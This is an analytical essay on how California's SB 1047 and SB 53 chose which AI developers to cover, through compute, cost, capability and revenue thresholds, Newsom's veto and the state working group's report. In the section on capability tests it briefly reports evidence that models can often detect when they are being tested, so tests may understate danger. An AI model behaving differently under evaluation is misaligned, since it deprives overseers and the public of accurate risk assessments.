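The August wording appears to contain a drafting mistake. The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for copies and modified versions for which the original developer kept some responsibility. In the California Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this. The *SB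 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version, with no minimum cost. Even under the literal reading, the original developer's testing procedure had to assess the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to the distinction between fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, it argued that the bill favoured models built on those of the largest companies, which would discourage new companies from training their own and strengthen the incumbents. The argument has some merit for a company choosing between a $9 million fine-tuning run with no duties and a $110 million training run subject to all the bill's duties, but few new companies were in a position to make that choice.

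### Updating the numbers after 2027

The committee's amendments also required the Frontier Model Division to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, setting the compute thresholds, measured in operations, for new models and for fine-tuning. If the Division missed the date, the existing thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

The analysis gives reasons to lower or raise the main threshold. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, in which case testing them all would waste effort and overwhelm the Division while models a thousand times larger were in use. When setting the threshold, the Division had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. A test result could no longer exempt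 an individual model, but a series of results could still lead the Division to change the threshold for all models.

Only the legislature, not regulators, could change the dollar amounts. The committee presented this as a reassurance to industry, but also acknowledged that legislators might have to act if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous.

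Regulators could raise the operation count as far as they liked, but lowering it below the number of operations that $100 million buys would have had no effect. At $2 per chip-hour, that number is 7.2 × 10^25. The committee's example of a dangerous model at 10^25 operations would have cost about $14 million to train at that price, and no regulation could have covered it unless a chip-hour cost more than $14.40. The law firm Orrick (2024) advised businesses in July that the annual revision might widen the bill's application, but the $100 million floor left very little room for that.

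In August, after complaints about the cost of a new institution, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes his statement that the changes had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders". The Board of Frontier Models, which the committee had created to supervise decisions about who fell under the bill, grew from five members to nine and had to approve every regulation. Its members could not have a financial interest in a company under its authority.

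The standard for setting the threshold also changed between June and the final text. The committee's version targeted models that "pose the greatest risk" of critical harm, while the final text targeted models that "pose significant risk". Some model always poses the greatest risk, even if all of them are safe. Under the final wording, regulators would have had to judge whether any model's risk was significant, and could have raised the threshold above every existing model if they found no such risk.

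### The definition the legislature passed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a list of the bill's versions, shows further amended texts on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. By the end, the one sentence of 5 June had become most of a page. Until 2027 a covered model was either of these:

- a model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", whose compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the start of training;
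- a covered model that somebody had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

From 2027, thresholds set by the agency would have replaced the two operation counts, but the two dollar thresholds would have remained. The inflation provision still refers to "the dollar amount" in the singular, as it did when the bill had only one, so it is not quite clear whether the $10 million would also have risen.

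### How much the bill lost

Supporters of the bill disagreed about whether the June amendment had severely weakened it or only narrowed it. MultiState reported the complaint that restricting the bill to the largest and best-financed developers weakened its purpose and durability.

The arithmetic gives some support to the harsher view. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer in 2028 gets 81 times as much out of each operation as in 2024. On the price assumptions above, the effective threshold also rises to 2.9 × 10^26 operations by then. The strongest model outside the bill in 2028 would therefore match what a 2024 developer could have achieved with about 240 times the original threshold. Dropping the equivalent-capability clause accounts for the factor of 81, and the $100 million floor for the remaining factor of about three. Under the Senate's definition, the strongest model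 outside the bill would still have matched only what a 2024 developer could have achieved at the original threshold.

Those who thought little was lost by dropping the equivalent-capability test could reply that the largest companies were about to spend far more than $100 million on a single run. If money buys capability, the first dangerous model would almost certainly be one of theirs, and the bill would cover it. A cheaper model that matched it later would be no surprise, and the government would have had time to respond. The cheaper model might have been exempt under the Senate's version anyway, in which case the change spared its developer only some paperwork.

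The point about exemptions holds only if the leading models were harmless. If they were dangerous, the Senate's version would have imposed the full duties on later developers of equally capable models. The floor removed those duties for developers whose costs were below $100 million.

If the first dangerous model costs $1 billion to train, algorithms improve threefold a year and computing gets cheaper at the rate above, the cost of matching that model falls about fourfold a year and reaches the $100 million floor in roughly 19 months. A legislature that began work on the day the danger was discovered could extend the law to cheaper models in that time if it moved quickly. California took 23 months and two bills to get from Wiener's first draft to a frontier AI law in force.

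## The veto of SB 1047 and the argument that size is the wrong test

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because he thought it had the wrong trigger. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) describes a choice between a threshold based on "the cost and number of computations" and an evaluation of a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that it took no account of whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, yet applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He added that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis"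 of AI capabilities.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on many other points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers had to adopt safety protocols, and that the state might be justified in acting alone. He did not mention perjury, liability or open-source models, which opponents had discussed at length in their letters.

### What the opponents objected to

Some of the largest companies opposed the bill for reasons that had little to do with its trigger. OpenAI (2024) wanted Congress and federal agencies to regulate the most advanced models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that states would compete with Washington for scarce experts. He praised Biden's executive order, which had used the same 10^26 threshold. Meta and Google made complaints that would apply to almost any trigger. *Why Silicon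 Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) quotes Meta as warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google as warning that the state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) accepted 10^26 operations and $100 million as starting thresholds. It asked for a state agency to have the power to raise them, which would narrow the bill's coverage, but did not ask for a power to lower them. It objected mainly to enforcement, because the state could seek large penalties before any harm had occurred and a new agency could influence safety methods that were still experimental. Anthropic proposed that companies above the threshold publish a safety plan of their own design and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Under the plans that Anthropic and others had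 already adopted, a company tested each generation of models for dangerous abilities and added precautions when it found them. The proposal would therefore use size to decide which companies needed a plan, and capability only to decide what precautions they took under it.

Anthropic also proposed that a fine-tuned model count as new once the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion, that is $100 million. The final bill's threshold was about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so Anthropic's version would have exempted more fine-tuners. In Anthropic's second letter, sent after the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic was now satisfied that the thresholds would affect large developers and mostly exempt small ones.

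Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, criticized the operation count itself. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) reports the company's argument that the count might not capture the abilities or risks of future models. That is a reason to want a different kind of trigger, but Wiener wrote that he was still waiting for a detailed proposal. Y Combinator also objected to the perjury penalty, the shutdown requirement and the effect on open-source developers.

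Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed any trigger that selected models for regulation. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called for "zero liability at the model layer" and for laws aimed at people who misuse models. He warned that more efficient training would let much smaller models match a 10^26 model, so the bill would soon cover start-ups. That warning applied to the Senate's version, but Wiener had deleted the equivalent-capability clause two weeks earlier. Midha also asked whether the $100 million included salaries and data, but the June text counted only computing power. His question about earlier training runs was fair.

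The firm's chief legal officer criticized the trigger again in August, in a letter that also objected to the bill's provisions on liability, perjury and shutdown. a16z (2024) argued that the $100 million floor would not protect start-ups, since many had raised more than that to train models. But a company can spread that money over several models, and the floor applied to the cost of computing for one. a16z also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number covered would at least triple within a year. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and by Wiener's account no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26.

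The firm's letter compared the threshold to export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Those controls limited a machine's speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations used in training. An iPhone 14, at the 15.8 trillion operations per second given in the letter, would take about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning until Wiener added one later that month.

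A coalition of trade associations and policy groups made the same basic objection in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The coalition also objected that an average market price would be very hard to establish because large cloud customers negotiate their own prices.

Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their objection to its duties, which was that developers could not control what users did with their products. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had already set out her reasons for opposing the duties in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She thought the necessary tests did not yet exist, the bill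 dealt with hypothetical risks, and its liability rules would discourage companies from releasing open models.

Four days after the joint letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote a second letter, about the trigger. They argued that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could use their influence over the regulators to protect their position. They wanted small firms to have a way "to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms". Earlier that month, Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the bill placing any burden on start-ups.

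The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill "overly and arbitrarily restrictive", according to CalChamber (2024). She mostly worried that students and researchers would lose access to open models. Newsom chose her to help lead the expert group he announced with the veto.

None of these opponents asked for a law that used capability tests to decide which models it covered. Newsom came closest when he wrote of evaluating actual risks, but he did not say who should do the evaluating or what result should bring a model under the law.

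### Would the deleted clause have answered Newsom?

For general-purpose models, the equivalent-capability clause would have addressed much of Newsom's first complaint, because it did not depend on training cost. Together, the clause and the limited duty exemption came closer to a test of "actual risks" than anything in the bill he vetoed.

But the clause would not have met Newsom's concern about "smaller, *specialized* models", because its benchmarks measured only general ability. It also did not address his complaint about how people use models.

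Legislators had little reason to think that restoring the clause would win Newsom's signature. The clause would have covered more developers as training became cheaper, and Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public in the same sentence in which he warned about small models. Zvi Mowshowitz put the remark about small models in bold in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and told readers to read it again. Newsom was faulting the bill for leaving small developers alone, which companies had spent months asking Wiener to do.

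The two worries are compatible. A reliable test of dangerous abilities would let a legislature cover a small dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one, but in 2024 nobody had such a test ready for legal use. Lofgren mainly argued that the science was too immature, and Newsom pointed to federal guidance that was still in development.

Immature capability tests do more damage when they decide whether a law applies than when the law requires them of developers it already covers. If a test misses a dangerous ability in a model from a covered developer, the developer still has to secure the model, and the attorney general can still examine its safety protocol. If the test decides coverage, the same mistake leaves the model outside the law. SB 1047's final text used tests only as a requirement for covered developers. Newsom's preference for "actual risks" would have required using them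 to decide coverage, unless he meant a different kind of initial filter.

Newsom's complaint about adaptability was stronger, since the agency that could have revised the bill's compute threshold from 2027 would have had no power to change the $100 million cost threshold.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Newsom's remarks about high-risk settings fit a different kind of law, which places duties on whoever uses AI for something sensitive. Under such a law, a hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to treat first would have duties that a shop using the same model to answer emails would not. This kind of law needs no compute threshold and covers small models as easily as large ones.

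Regulating specific uses of AI suits harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring. California was already writing such laws, and Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. When Lofgren complained in August that SB 1047 ignored existing harms, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He listed nine other bills, on subjects from deepfakes to automated decisions, and explained that the legislature usually handles such problems one bill at a time. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, also wanted both kinds of law. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi agreed with the House members that the bill did nothing about deepfakes and said that it was not supposed to be the only AI law.

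The setting in which a model is used is a much weaker guide to the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent will not identify themselves as a high-risk user, and may use the same chatbot that answers the shop's emails. Newsom was right that the bill's standards applied even when customers did nothing risky, but they applied to the developer, and the shop would have had no duties. Since any customer can ask for help with a weapon, the developer has to find out beforehand whether the model could provide it.

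Opponents made the argument more directly, saying the law should punish the person who does the harm. a16z pointed out in its letter that federal law already forbids biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Midha compared the bill to making car manufacturers liable for crashes caused by drivers who had modified their cars. Anthropic disagreed. It said courts rightly would not blame a laptop's maker if a terrorist used it to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent that, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

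Anthropic's distinction is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. It is weaker once the developer publishes the parameters, because other people can train the refusals away, and Midha's modified car becomes the better comparison. Even so, the developer decides whether to publish and can test the model first. Criminal law works mostly after the event, so it is little use against an attacker who expects to die or lives beyond the reach of American courts. Mowshowitz similarly objected that the state has no way to enforce rules on how people use models.

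As an alternative for weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical materials and equipment needed to make them. These controls would apply whether someone learned the method from a small model, a large model or a textbook, so they avoid the problem of choosing a trigger. They would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need only a computer.

### The reply that the largest models come first

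Wiener told Lofgren that the focus on size was "intentional", because the largest models had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave a related reason in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They feared severe risks from the *next* generation of AI, and the bill would cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

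The defence assumes only that new general abilities usually appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so testing those models gives the earliest warning. It can hold even if small models later become as dangerous as large ones. On this view, a 2024 model trained with a tenth of the compute could safely go untested because larger models had already been tested and had not shown the ability to cause a catastrophe.

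This is a good reason to regulate the largest models first, but not to regulate only them. A warning is useful only if the state can act on it, and the bill's $100 million floor would have excluded cheaper models with the same ability.

Newsom's "false sense of security" objection is weaker than it sounds. He offered no evidence that the public would become careless because a law covered some dangerous models and missed others, and the same objection could be made to any law that starts with part of a problem. His veto also left the largest models without the bill's safeguards.

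The defenders' reply does not answer Newsom's point about specialised models. A biology model learns from different data, so it could reach a dangerous ability before a general-purpose model does. Biden's order had addressed this with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Newsom did not ask for such a threshold in his message, and Wiener did not mention one in either letter. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost about $139,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A biological threshold at that level would have needed an exemption from the $100 million floor, and it would have put the bill's duties on the small developers Wiener had promised to leave out.

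## The California working group's report on thresholds

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to advise California on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their team became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Newsom wanted advice on using and governing generative AI in general, including guardrails against its risks, but the group mostly confined itself to frontier models. It did not draft a bill and took no position on any existing one.

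The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, invited comments, and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had written to state leaders in support of SB 1047. Newsom had criticized that bill for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. His office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) presented the draft as the "empirical, science-based analysis" he had asked for.

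The group defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models, and Covington's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) repeats that description. The group's eight examples from March 2025 included Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, two Chinese models whose developers almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The group therefore counted as frontier models some that the usual legal threshold would miss.

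### Four kinds of threshold

The report's chapter on scoping discusses how a law should choose whom it covers. The group defined a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts everyone above that value under more scrutiny. American law has many thresholds. Businesses with annual revenue under $500,000 can be exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve. The group conceded that all thresholds are crude, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp line, and because lawmakers end up regulating what they can measure.

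It sorted the possible thresholds for AI into four kinds and found a parallel for each in another field.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Parallel in another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with ten or fewer employees need not keep certain logs of workplace injuries |
| The cost of the model | Computing used in training | Plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
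| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

Training compute falls under cost because it is a resource the developer spends. Comparing it to pollution permits makes it look like a better trigger than it is, because a ton of pollutant is harmful in itself, while a computing operation used in training harms nobody and matters only for the capability it may produce.

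The lead limit is a better parallel. Two competent laboratories that test the same toy should get nearly the same figure, and a manufacturer can find out in advance whether its product will pass. A capability trigger would need tests that are just as consistent and predictable, which nobody could guarantee in 2025 for tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

The group advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit the purpose of the law. To protect start-ups, they might exempt developers with few employees or low revenue. To prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they might select models by testing for those abilities. If they feared large-scale disruption, they might look at how widely people used a model. SB 1047 was mainly about mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so under this advice its natural trigger would have been measured capability. However, the group also said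 that practical difficulties might justify a substitute, and that lawmakers had usually chosen compute.

### The practical criteria

The group picked out three considerations that a drafter should weigh once the purpose is clear.

*Determination time* is the point at which anyone can know whether the threshold applies. Developers know their compute first, their test results later and their number of users last. A late determination leaves the developer less time to prepare and rules out some duties altogether. The group's example was a duty on handling training data, which is hard to impose on a developer that learns it is covered only after release.

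*Measurability* covers how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. The group warned that without agreement, a law can stall while the parties argue about measurement.

*External verifiability* is whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. The group cited earlier AI rules in New York, where regulated companies decided for themselves whether the rules applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. The concern also fits other chapters of the report, where the group used the tobacco and oil industries as examples of companies that knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public, but was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

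By July, SB 53 would have directed the Attorney General to consider all three criteria when updating the bill's definitions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### What the group recommended

The report was most critical of thresholds based on the developer's characteristics and called such thresholds generally undesirable. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and possibly risky model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

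This is a good argument against counting employees but a weaker one against using revenue, which the group did not discuss separately. A company can have a small staff and very large sales. If a law requires both high revenue and a large training run, it excludes the huge company in another industry, which has not trained such a model. The DeepSeek objection still applies, because a revenue test would miss a company that builds a dangerous model before it earns much money.

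In its heading on compute, the working group said that cost-level thresholds "should not be used alone". It acknowledged that compute can be measured early and fairly reliably, and that the measurement can be checked. But it said that better algorithms, the shift to inference, distillation and training on machine-generated data make compute less useful as a threshold. It also said that models handling different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

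The working group concluded that compute, if lawmakers used it at all, would work best as a cheap initial filter to find developers that might deserve a closer look. The group cited Heim and Koessler, who had recommended much the same a year earlier.

The group also preferred a compute threshold to a dollar threshold because it thought costs were harder to compare between developers. This reasoning counts against the $100 million floor that Wiener had added to SB 1047. The report describes SB 1047 as having a $100 million threshold but does not mention that the bill also required 10^26 operations.

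The group called test results and observed impact "promising" for safety laws, but thought neither was ready to use. It is hard to decide which tests to trust. The group hoped that the American and British government institutes that test models before release would offer some guidance, and that companies' own safety frameworks might grow into an industry consensus, with outside auditors checking the results. Measuring impact is hard because developers of open models often do not know how many people use them, so the information would have to come from companies that host models for download or run them for customers.

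The working group did not recommend a figure for any threshold. It mentioned 10^26, 10^25 and $100 million only as examples of what other lawmakers had tried. It argued most firmly that a law should include a way to change both the numbers and the quantities it measures. It pointed to the European Union, where the Commission may also consider benchmark results, energy use or a reach of 10,000 registered business users, and a panel of scientists can issue an alert about a model that the thresholds do not cover. The chapter does not propose who in California should have the power to make these changes or how often they should use it.

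### Comments on the draft

More than 60 people and organisations sent comments. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments. The group summarised them without naming anyone, so most contributors' views are known only in outline. Many agreed that thresholds had to change over time. Some thought a compute threshold was useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject it more firmly, but everyone who discussed it acknowledged serious flaws.

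The final version moved closer to the critics' position. The group wrote that it had strengthened its case against relying only on training compute and put more weight on updating thresholds. It also added a discussion of distillation and more efficient algorithms, and noted that the kind of use matters as well as the number of users, since a model that helps decide who gets a job or a loan can do harm even with few users. In a new passage, the group raised the problem of models that other companies adapt, on which SB 1047's drafters had changed their minds three times, but said only that a proportionate law had to address it.

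The most detailed public comment on the chapter came from Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, they supported compute thresholds more strongly than the group did. They argued that inference had not broken the link between training compute and ability, because for any fixed amount of inference, models trained with more compute still tended to do better. They wanted the group to explicitly recommend using compute as the initial filter and capability evaluations to make up for its weaknesses. The final report includes both parts of this idea but does not recommend combining them.

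They also proposed four more criteria, none of which the group added to its list:

- how closely the measure follows the risk;
- how hard it is to evade;
- how clearly a company can tell whether it is covered;
- how well the measure keeps its meaning over time.

By their own assessment, compute thresholds are clear and hard to evade, while capability thresholds track risk better and stay useful longer. Resistance to evasion would have been the most useful criterion to add. Arnold and Bernardo recognized that distilled models are a problem for any compute threshold, and suggested that how the law treats them should depend on the duty it imposes. A law that only requires paperwork may need just one set of documents for a family of similar models, but a law meant to prevent a particular kind of misuse may have to cover the distilled copies too.

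Much of their letter was about updating the thresholds. They expected legislators to leave out an updating mechanism unless someone pressed for one, and they suggested ways to ease the fear that an agency would extend its own powers. One was a purpose clause that would limit updated thresholds to covering, for example, only the most advanced models in at least one domain. They used SB 1047 as a cautionary example, wrongly stating that its final text had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. That text would have let a state agency reset the operation counts from 2027.

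Other organisations said less about the chapter. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, welcomed using cost and other measures alongside compute and said the subject needed more study. Anthropic praised the draft's emphasis on transparency and pointed to its own policy, under which test results trigger stricter security. Anthropic did not say which companies or models a law should cover.

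### Whether the criteria settle the choice

The group's starting principle favours capability thresholds for any law meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, but two of its three practical criteria, timing and measurability, favour compute and revenue thresholds.

The thresholds are harder to compare on verifiability. The group considered capability easier to verify than compute, since outsiders may be able to reproduce a test result, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's computers. But outsiders need permission to run the test. In its chapter on transparency, the group reported that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection. Until the law grants that protection, capability's advantage is mostly theoretical for models whose parameters the developer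 keeps private. Audited revenue is probably the easiest to verify, but the group did not consider its verifiability.

The timing criterion is also a weaker objection to capability thresholds than it seems. It was a serious obstacle for SB 1047, which required a developer to secure a model before training it. But the group mainly favoured disclosure, outside assessment and reports of harmful incidents, and a developer can do nearly all of this at or after release, when test results exist. A law that requires developers to publish safeguards for models above a certain capability level does not need to identify those models before training.

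The main difficulty is measurement, which the group's own evidence shows had been only partly solved. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. In May Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The leading companies were therefore already using test results to trigger precautions. But each had written its own definition of the trigger, and a statute would need one that applied to every company. Google's critical level was reached when a model cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more, while Anthropic's concerned help with weapons for people with a basic technical education.

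Anthropic made its decision on the basis of doubt and at its own expense, which a legislature cannot easily copy. A law that applied whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a danger would have to specify how much doubt is enough. SB 1047's early exemption had the same problem with the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility".

The tests were unreliable. The group cited new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test might understate the danger. The Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose score on a mathematics benchmark was substantially different when the research organisation Epoch AI ran the test independently. If a legal trigger relied on such a score, a discrepancy like that could decide whether a company had broken the law.

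The group did not discuss another gap in capability triggers. A model has to be tested before anyone can know whether it meets the trigger, so the law must first say which developers have to test. This is the best argument for the initial filter.

But a dangerous model below the compute filter is never tested, and the working group should have worried more about this given its own example. It used DeepSeek to reject thresholds based on a developer's size, and elsewhere noted that DeepSeek's R1 showed how little compute a given level of performance now took. The example is as much a reason to distrust a compute filter as a threshold based on headcount.

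The group's advice not to use compute alone leaves open whether a second measure should add models or remove them. The two versions of SB 1047 had shown that it can do either. The group admired the European arrangement, in which the other measures add models, but did not recommend that California copy it. A legislator could therefore follow the advice by adding a revenue test to a compute threshold, even if the law then covered fewer developers.

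A compute filter would have to be set low to catch capable models that are cheap to train. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a filter meant to last three years without revision has to start at 1/27 of the compute that a dangerous model needs today. Such a low filter may cover fewer small developers than one might expect. The projection quoted earlier for the end of 2028 implies that lowering the filter from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would only about double the number of models to test.

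## SB 53: 10^26 operations, then company revenue

Wiener introduced his second bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, and for its first months it was mainly about whistleblowers. The version the Senate passed 37–0 on 28 May protected employees who reported dangers at AI companies and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents came later, in the Assembly, according to the final-vote analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). By 8 July, three weeks after the working group's report, the bill had turned several of the group's recommendations into duties and needed a trigger for them.

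### Three definitions in one summer

The July text applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, at least one foundation model" with more than 10^26 operations. It had no cost or revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this version in its analysis for a 16 July hearing.

SB 1047 had covered models one at a time. Under the July text, a single large training run made a company subject to duties that also covered its other foundation models, including those trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A company could leave a model out of its safety protocol by explaining publicly why the model did not pose "material catastrophic risks". This loosely resembled SB 1047's limited duty exemption, except that the company decided for itself without certifying anything. The committee tightened the wording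 to require that the model be "incapable" of posing such risks.

The July text also told the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. The committee's analysis says the new definition could use "model capabilities or monetary resources" instead of compute alone. This allowed for a capability trigger, but the Attorney General could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. A capability test could have covered a rich company with an efficient model, but not a start-up with an equally capable one. If the Attorney General thought small developers were dangerous, he had to ask the legislature for a new law.

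At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to also require that a large developer have had gross revenue above $100 million in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented this as a response to the working group's view that compute alone was an imperfect way to decide coverage, and as a way to spare small start-ups. Only the second reason is sound, because an additional revenue requirement can only remove developers from coverage, and the working group had worried more about capable models that a compute threshold would miss. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, which had mentioned it on 7 July when describing its own transparency framework.

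The text of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, counted the revenue of affiliated companies, and gave developers below the threshold lighter duties instead of none. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) introduces the changes since July with the words "To address opposition concerns". Chambers of commerce and technology trade groups still opposed the bill that month, so the higher threshold was probably a concession to them. The Senate's floor analysis reports the $500 million figure, but neither analysis explains why it was chosen.

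The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The table shows how the three versions would have treated three invented companies, each of which has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. (The duties themselves also changed between versions.)

| Last year's revenue | 8 July | 16 July | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
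| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The September text was therefore kinder than the July committee's to the middle company and stricter on the smallest one.

The Chamber of Progress attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" in a letter that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes, but neither the July nor the September text had one. The group may have been working from an earlier draft, or it may have mistaken the revenue test for a cost test. It wanted a threshold based on "model capabilities, deployment context, and specific use cases" instead. Opponents of SB 1047 had not asked for capability to decide coverage. The group also complained that the bill's references to models evading human control lacked "clear technical criteria",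 but its letter gave no criteria for the capability threshold it preferred.

### The two tiers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in an online collection of AI laws, defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

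A foundation model must have broad training data, a general-purpose design and the ability to adapt to many different tasks. A biology model trained only on genetic sequences would not qualify, however much compute its training used. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom complained that it ignored "smaller, specialized models". SB 53, which he signed, excludes small models through its operation count and specialised ones through its definition of a foundation model.

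Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company;
- report critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
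- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- let covered employees report dangers without retaliation.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
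- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- avoid false statements about whether it follows its framework.

The lower tier requires little of a company, since most of what it must publish would appear in ordinary product documentation. It may not carry a fine either, since the floor analysis and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) both describe the civil penalty as applying to large frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

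The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that earned $300 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 stays in the lower tier until the end of 2026, whatever it releases. A laboratory with billions from investors stays there as long as it has no sales. The test counts all revenue, including affiliates' revenue and revenue from outside AI, so a small laboratory moves up when a large company buys control of it. A shareholder without control is not an affiliate, however much it has invested. The $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, unlike SB 1047's cost floor.

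### Whose operations count

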